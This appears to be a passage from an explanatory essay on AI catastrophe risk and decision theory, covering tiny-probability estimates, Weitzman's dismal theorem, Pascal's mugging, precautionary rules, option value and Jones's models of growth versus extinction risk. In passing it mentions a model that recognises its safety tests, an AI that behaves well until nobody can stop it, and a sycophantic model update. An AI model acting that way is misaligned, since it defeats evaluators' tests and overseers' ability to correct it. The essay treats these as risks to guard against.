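The chance is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the estimate.

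American physicists made a mistake of this kind in 1954, when they expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion, and checking their arithmetic would not have exposed that error.

The argument does not show that every remote danger is a one-in-a-million danger. A flawed proof that a bridge is safe does not mean the bridge will probably fall. The result depends on how likely the disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed, and Narayanan and Kapoor could object that this number is also a guess. But defending the one-in-a-billion claim requires a very confident guess. If the safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be less than one in a million, or the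 possibility of a flaw would more than double the total risk.

The possibility of bad reasoning matters much less for moderate estimates than for very small ones. Suppose the panel's 2 percent estimate has a one-in-ten chance of resting on bad reasoning. If the true risk in that case were 0.1 percent, the total would fall slightly to 1.8 percent, and if it were 20 percent, the total would rise to 3.8 percent. The superforecasters' estimate of a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction from AI by 2030 is far more sensitive to such errors. If they allowed a 1 percent chance that their reasoning was wrong and that the AI experts' figure of 0.02 percent was right, their estimate would triple.

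A second argument helps if it can be right when the first is wrong. Two independent arguments, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, would both fail only one time in a million. In the collider example, that would bring the total back down to about two in a billion. If both arguments relied on the same assumption about lithium, the second would add almost nothing. Similarly, when an AI developer defends a model with several tests, the extra tests add almost nothing if the model can recognise all of them.

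### Which forecasts could be tested

This evidence favours looking ahead to future systems. Nobody has an argument strong enough to justify treating the chance of catastrophe as zero, and people can find a missing safeguard by working through a scenario even if they disagree about how likely it is. The evidence gives little support to thresholds based on an absolute chance of catastrophe, because whether a company had crossed one could depend on which forecasters were chosen. People who prefer to study current systems are right that the forecasts can be tested only when they concern smaller harms.

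The expert panel has already made one such forecast, in which the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The experts think such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies roughly a 31 percent chance by then. One event would be too little evidence to judge the experts' accuracy, so the institute could ask them to forecast the yearly number of AI incidents that kill 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 people.

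If forecasters predicted the smaller incidents well for several years, and the larger ones became rarer at the rate they expected, there would be some basis for extending the pattern to even larger ones. If they were wrong by a factor of ten about events that kill 100 people, their estimates for 800 million deaths would deserve very little trust. Even a good record would not cover a disaster with no smaller versions, such as an AI that behaved well until nobody could stop it. For that case, two teams could independently build risk models, then publish their estimates for every step. Researchers could use the steps on which the teams differed most to decide which experiments to run first.

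## Deciding what to do about an unlikely catastrophe

Forecasters disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe, but companies and governments still have to decide how much to spend on preventing one. They usually start from expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the bank that dismissed its loan officers estimates a 2 percent chance that its scoring system will fail and cost it $1 billion. The expected loss is $20 million, so the bank should hire spare loan officers if they would remove the danger for less than that.

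This rule works well for losses that are frequent and small compared with the bank's resources, because good and bad years average out. A single $1 billion loss might close the bank, leaving no later years to offset it. Economists allow for this by measuring well-being, or utility, instead of money. A risk-averse person loses more utility from a fall in income than they gain from an equal rise, so a risk-averse bank would pay more than $20 million to avoid the risk. It would still have to choose a probability and a worst case, and the answer can depend almost entirely on those choices.

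### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proved that a version of this problem arises. His main example was global warming, but he listed "runaway computer systems" among the few other disasters that might be as bad.

Let $C$ be people's future consumption as a share of today's, and let $y = \ln C$, so that $y$ is zero if nothing changes and very negative after a disaster. Suppose $y$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. If people know $s$, they can almost ignore extreme disasters, because a bell curve's tails shrink faster than exponentially.

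In practice they have to estimate $s$ from limited evidence. Since they can't be sure of its value, they have to average over all the values it might have, and the larger ones make extreme disasters much more likely. The average is no longer a bell curve. If people have $n$ observations and prior knowledge of strength $k$, its tail shrinks only as a power of $y$:

$$f(y) \propto |y|^{-(n+k)}$$

This is a fat-tailed distribution. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number turns the distribution back into a bell curve, because the observations include so few extreme events.

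The last step is to value consumption in the bad outcomes. In a standard utility function, one extra unit of consumption is worth $C^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures risk aversion and is often about 2. Since $C = e^y$, this equals $e^{-\eta y}$. Multiplying by the probability gives

$$e^{-\eta y}\,|y|^{-(n+k)}$$

As $y$ becomes more negative, the first part grows exponentially and the second shrinks much more slowly, so the total over all outcomes is infinite. People would then give up any amount of consumption today for one guaranteed unit in the future. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

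The product becomes large only when $y$ is far below zero. With $\eta = 2$ and $n + k = 10$, it is about 0.002 at $y = -5$, 0.05 at $y = -10$ and 23,000 at $y = -20$. But people would starve long before consumption fell to its level at $y = -20$, which is two billionths of today's.

Weitzman therefore added a floor, a level of consumption below which everyone dies. He derived it from the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay for a slightly lower chance of death. This is about 100 years of consumption for one person. He thought it should be much higher for the survival of civilisation, and tried 1,000 years. With that figure and $\eta = 2$, people would give up 83 percent of their consumption to remove a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ended all life. With 100 years, they would give up 33 percent. The answer is now finite, but it still depends heavily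 on a number that nobody knows how to measure.

### What the theorem requires

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied that the dismal theorem's conditions rarely hold, first in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) and more fully in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). One condition is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such a utility function would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, which Nordhaus finds unrealistic.

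The theorem's other condition is a fat enough tail. Nordhaus looked at output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and found falls of at least 15 percent in 11 percent of the ten-year periods. The frequency of falls dropped quickly enough with their severity that, by his calculation, the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least about 4, higher than economists normally observe. The right figure is probably 3, because he estimated the tail from cumulative probabilities and then used the result in a formula for probability density. For the most severe collapses, his estimate of the tail implies a threshold of only about 2.4, close to the usual value of 2. A collapsing country can also get help from its neighbours, but no such help would be available if the whole world collapsed.

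Nordhaus's more useful objection is that the theorem contains no policies. If nobody could stop the very largest asteroids, their probability would make no difference to what people should do about the smaller ones. He suggests checking how a decision changes as planners consider rarer events. Suppose a city bans building within 100 metres of an earthquake fault, based on the worst earthquake it expects in a century, then repeats the analysis for the worst in 1,000 years and in 10,000. If the safe distance settles at 200 metres, the city can stop there. If it keeps growing, to 400 metres and then 1,000, the decision depends on the rarest earthquakes and there is no best policy. An AI company could likewise redo its safety plan for worse and worse accidents.

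In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman had already answered that removing the infinity solves little. Analysts can cap the utility function or cut off the tail, but the result is still a very large number that depends on where they set the limit. He wanted economists to admit this to politicians instead of leaving out the extreme cases to get a crisp answer. That is good advice, but a government can't use the theorem to decide how much to spend, because an analyst can get almost any figure by moving the limit.

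### Pascal's mugging

Expected utility also has a problem when the probability is tiny and the stakes have no upper limit. Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out in full but definable in a few symbols. Adding one more symbol makes the threat vastly larger but barely less plausible, so multiplying the probability by the number of deaths always favours paying.

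*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns this into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to him. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days in exchange for one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

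Philosophers have proposed several ways to stop the mugger:

- Pascal could put a limit on utility. If no outcome can be worth more than a trillion happy days, the mugger's best possible offer is worth a ten-thousandth of a day. But Pascal would then also have to say that, close enough to the limit, saving another billion people hardly matters.
- He could ignore very small probabilities, as *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests while admitting that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. An engineer who ignored every chance below one in 100,000 could dismiss each of 10,000 bolts in an aircraft, even if together they gave it nearly a 10 percent chance of crashing.
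- He could lower the probability in proportion to the number of people at stake, because very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of so many. The economist Robin Hanson suggested this "leverage penalty". Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* notes Yudkowsky's objection that it might also penalise claims that are probable enough to take seriously.
- He could argue that the mugger is just as likely to do the opposite of what he promises. Readers of Yudkowsky's post disagreed about this, since people keep their word somewhat more often than chance.

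Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his calculations. This is sensible, because when a stranger's offer seems to be worth trillions, Pascal is much more likely to have made an error than to have found a good deal. All of these proposals have awkward consequences. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have proved that anyone who refuses to pursue tiny chances of enormous gains must either sometimes reject a much larger gain because it is slightly less likely, or have circular preferences.

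Pascal's mugging is a poor comparison for a government considering AI risk, because many published estimates of that risk are around 1 percent or higher, and people routinely insure their houses against smaller chances of fire. The mugging is a better comparison for an individual donor, who may have only a tiny chance of preventing a disaster. In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks only for a pint of beer and argues from plausible facts about the long-term future that buying it could affect humanity's fate.

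### Rules that do without probabilities

Another response is to use a rule that doesn't need the probability, such as maximin, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The bank's worst outcome is a loss of $1 million if it hires the spare officers and $1 billion if it doesn't, so under maximin it should hire them. The usual objection is that it should still hire them under this rule even if the chance of failure were one in a trillion. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that a person who followed maximin consistently could never cross a road, since the worst outcome is death.

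The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle, which forbids anything that might cause serious harm, because inaction may cause serious harm too and the principle would forbid both. For catastrophes he accepts a narrower principle, under which regulators give the worst case special weight even when they can't estimate its probability, but also consider the precaution's costs and any new dangers it creates. He would consider maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, only when the probabilities are truly unknown, the worst case is much worse than the alternatives, and avoiding it doesn't require an enormous sacrifice.

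These conditions exclude cases like crossing the road, but they don't settle most of the argument about AI. People who think AI will cure common diseases see a long pause as an enormous sacrifice, while those who expect modest benefits do not. People also disagree about whether a panel of experts answering "2 percent" gives us a probability or shows that nobody knows the probability.

Nassim Taleb, who writes about risk, and four co-authors argued for a stricter rule in a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle. For local harms, they accept the usual weighing of harms against benefits. For ruin, meaning irreversible harm that can spread through the whole world, they would require anyone proposing an activity that risks it to show that the activity is safe, because small chances of ruin add up. An activity with a one in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation each year has about a 63 percent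 chance of doing so within 1,000 years, and no benefit in the years before can compensate for that.

The arithmetic is right for a danger that continues, but it does not apply to one that lasts ten years and then stops. The rule also fails when every option carries some chance of ruin, as it would if AI could both cause a deadly epidemic and help stop one. People still have to judge which dangers can spread without limit. Taleb and his co-authors put genetically modified crops in that class. Weitzman, who was just as worried about fat tails, thought a disaster from such crops extremely unlikely, because countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature and the traits people breed into crops rarely help the plants survive in the wild.

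### Keeping options open

People can often learn more about a danger by waiting, so they have reason to prefer choices they can undo. Economists call the benefit of being able to change course "option value". Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish the files of an AI model, which it could never take back. It sees a 60 percent chance that publishing will do good worth 100 and a 40 percent chance that it will do harm worth 120. Publishing now has an expected value of 60 − 48 = 12, so it looks worthwhile. But suppose a year of testing would show which case is true, and the delay would reduce the benefit to 90. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54, because the company would publish only if the model was safe.

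The extra 42 depends entirely on what the company learns. If the year of testing revealed nothing, the company would lose part of the benefit and still have to gamble.

Irreversibility can also count against precaution. Weitzman described this as a dilemma for climate policy, because greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, but a power station built to replace coal is also expensive to undo if it proves unnecessary. He doubted that people could wait for a clear warning and then change course. By his figures, about 70 percent of the carbon dioxide people add to the air remains after 10 years, 35 percent after 100 and 20 percent after 1,000.

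Some decisions about AI are much easier to reverse than others. A developer can withdraw a model within a day or two if it runs on the developer's own computers, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update, but it can't withdraw a model that people have downloaded. A bank that replaced its loan officers with AI may need years to rebuild that staff. Option value therefore supports more caution about open releases and dependence on AI than about a product that the company can switch off.

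### How much the distant future adds

Nick Bostrom argues that preventing an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, should take priority over almost everything else. His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* estimates that the Earth could support at least $10^{16}$ more human lives if it stayed habitable for a billion years. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth $10^{16} \times 10^{-8} = 10^8$ lives, or 100 million. His proposed rule of thumb is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome for humanity.

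The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the calculation without rejecting concern for future people. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that anyone who saves humanity this century leaves it exposed to the dangers of the next. Suppose the chance of extinction is $r$ in every century and each century that humanity survives has value $v$. The expected value of the future is

$$v(1-r) + v(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

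Reducing this century's risk by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, raises the expected value of the future by exactly $fv$, where $v$ is the value of one century. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20 percent or 1 percent. Halving a higher risk lowers the chance of catastrophe by more, but the future it protects is also expected to be shorter, and the two effects cancel.

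Bostrom's huge numbers apply again if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.01 percent in every later one. Humanity could then expect another 10,000 centuries if it survived this one, and halving this century's risk would add 1,000 centuries to its expected future. Many people who worry about AI believe in such a "time of perils", for example because they expect a well-designed superintelligence to prevent later disasters. Thorstad asks for evidence that the risk will fall that far and stay that low, but there is little so far.

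Governments may not need to settle this. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, share the goal of preventing catastrophes but think the longtermist argument goes too far, because it implies that people alive today should accept extreme sacrifices for a slightly lower risk, which a democratic government could not ask of them. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on prevention than governments do now. Thorstad's objection barely weakens this case, since even one century of human life includes everyone alive today.

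### What precaution costs

Delaying AI also has a cost if AI would make people richer or healthier. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has modelled this trade-off. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that increases consumption by 10 percent a year but has a chance $\delta$ of killing everyone in each year of use. If $g$ is the growth rate and $v$ is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption, it is worth continuing as long as

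$$\delta v \le g$$

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so $v$ is about 6. A risk of 2 percent a year is then as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, which is more than the 10 percent gain, so people should switch the AI off immediately. If the risk is 1 percent, they should run it at first. As they get richer, their lives become more valuable compared with additional consumption, and they should stop when $v$ reaches 10.

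How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with a risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.

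Jones also considered a single gamble, in which the AI either kills everyone at once or is safe afterwards. With a risk aversion of 2, people should accept at most a 4.9 percent chance of extinction in return for 10 percent growth. Even infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1 percent, because this utility function has an upper bound. If the AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years instead of 100, the limit would rise to 29 percent, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does.

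In Jones's model, the case for taking a large risk depends much more on medicine than on wealth. The model leaves out some reasons for caution. It treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, which many would dispute. It also offers only a choice between using the AI and not using it, though Jones acknowledges that a delay could be worthwhile if people used the time to make the AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the model to allow for a pause. Its author later found an error in the code, and the corrected version recommends a pause in some cases.

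In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes AI is coming anyway and notes that US agencies value a life at about $10 million. Removing a 1 percent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over two decades, that amount would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year on safety.

This assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. In Jones's main example, spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and a full year of GDP would remove half of that removable part. He calculates that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. This looks much too high, because on his own figures a reduction of a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 per person, while the spending would cost about $134,000. The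 equations in this draft appear to count ten years of benefit from the spending but only one year of its cost. If all ten years of cost were included, spending would be worthwhile in this example only if a year of GDP could remove more than about 80 percent of the removable risk.

Safety work could still be a good investment after the correction. The first few billion dollars might do much more good than Jones assumes, and a larger risk would justify more spending. But the correction does mean that a high value of life doesn't justify spending unless there is effective safety work to fund.

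### Acting now or waiting for a warning

A simple model can show when it makes sense to protect against a danger before anyone knows that it is real. Let $q$ be the chance that the danger is real, and $w$ the chance that, if it is, a warning comes early enough to prepare. Protection costs $c$ and is fully effective. Without it, a real danger causes a loss of $L$ (here $L$ stands for the loss and not for lead time). Acting now costs $c$. The expected cost of waiting is

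$$qwc + q(1-w)L$$

The first part is the cost of buying protection after a warning, and the second is the loss when no warning comes in time.

For the bank, $q$ is 2 percent, $c$ is $1 million and $L$ is $1 billion. Suppose it thinks a timely warning is 80 percent likely. Waiting then has an expected cost of $16,000 for late protection plus $4 million for unprotected failures, so the bank should spend the $1 million now. Waiting is cheaper only if

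$$w > \frac{L - c/q}{L - c} = \frac{1{,}000 - 50}{1{,}000 - 1} \approx 95\%$$

The required chance of a warning changes with the size of the loss and the chance that the danger is real.

| Chance the danger is real | Loss of 100c | Loss of 1,000c | Loss of 10,000c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | always wait | always wait | 90% |
| 0.5% | always wait | 80% | 98% |
| 2% | 51% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

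"Always wait" means that protection costs at least as much as the expected loss, so nobody should buy it before a warning. In the lower right of the table, people should act at once unless they are almost certain of being warned. Forecasters who estimate the risk at 2 percent and 10 percent should therefore often make the same decision, but estimates of 0.1 percent and 2 percent can lead to opposite decisions.

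False alarms make waiting less attractive because people pay for protection they don't need. If there is a 20 percent chance of a false alarm when the danger isn't real, the chance of a timely warning that the bank needs to justify waiting rises only from 95 to 96 percent. Repeated false alarms can do more harm by leading directors to ignore real warnings. If they ignore one in five, even a perfect detector gives the bank only an 80 percent chance of responding in time.

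Imperfect protection makes waiting more attractive. If protection prevents only a tenth of the expected loss, the bank should use the column for a loss of 100$c$, and the chance of a warning needed to justify waiting falls from 95 to 51 percent. In Jones's figures, a life is worth $10 million, about 1,200 times the cost per person of spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years. The middle column would therefore be roughly right for extinction if that spending removed the whole risk, but under his assumption about effectiveness it would remove only about 3 percent of the risk. At a 2 percent risk of extinction, it would then be better to wait even with no chance of a warning.

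The three positions on safety analysis differ mainly over $w$. People who prefer to study current systems expect it to be high, and people who want to look ahead expect it to be low. Supporters of capability thresholds think companies can raise it by testing often and leaving a wide margin.

If better monitoring raised $w$ from 80 to 96 percent, the expected cost of waiting would fall from about $4 million to $820,000. Acting now would limit the bank's cost to $1 million, so the bank should pay at most $180,000 for the monitoring. Reaching 96 percent is also difficult, because a test has to detect the ability, the company has to respond, and the safeguard has to be ready. If each step independently works 98 percent of the time, all three work only 94 percent of the time, and the bank should still act now.

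Companies and governments have good reason to adopt safeguards early against catastrophes that people could not recover from, if the safeguards are cheap and likely to work. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a good candidate. When a safeguard is expensive or unproven, they have better reason to spend first on research, testing and ways to introduce it faster, so that they can make better use of a later warning. For smaller, recoverable harms, they can usually wait and learn from systems in use.

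Better evidence about $w$ would settle more of the dispute than another survey about the chance of catastrophe. By the rule of three, we would need to observe about 60 comparable dangers, all caught in time, to be 95 percent confident that $w$ is above 95 percent. Nobody has that many cases to study, but companies could learn something from drills. An outside inspector could plant signs of a dangerous ability in a company's test results without telling the staff, then record whether they noticed and how long they took to put the safeguard in place. If one drill in ten failed, the company could hardly claim more than a 90 percent chance of responding to a real warning, and for a danger like the bank's, it should buy the protection now.
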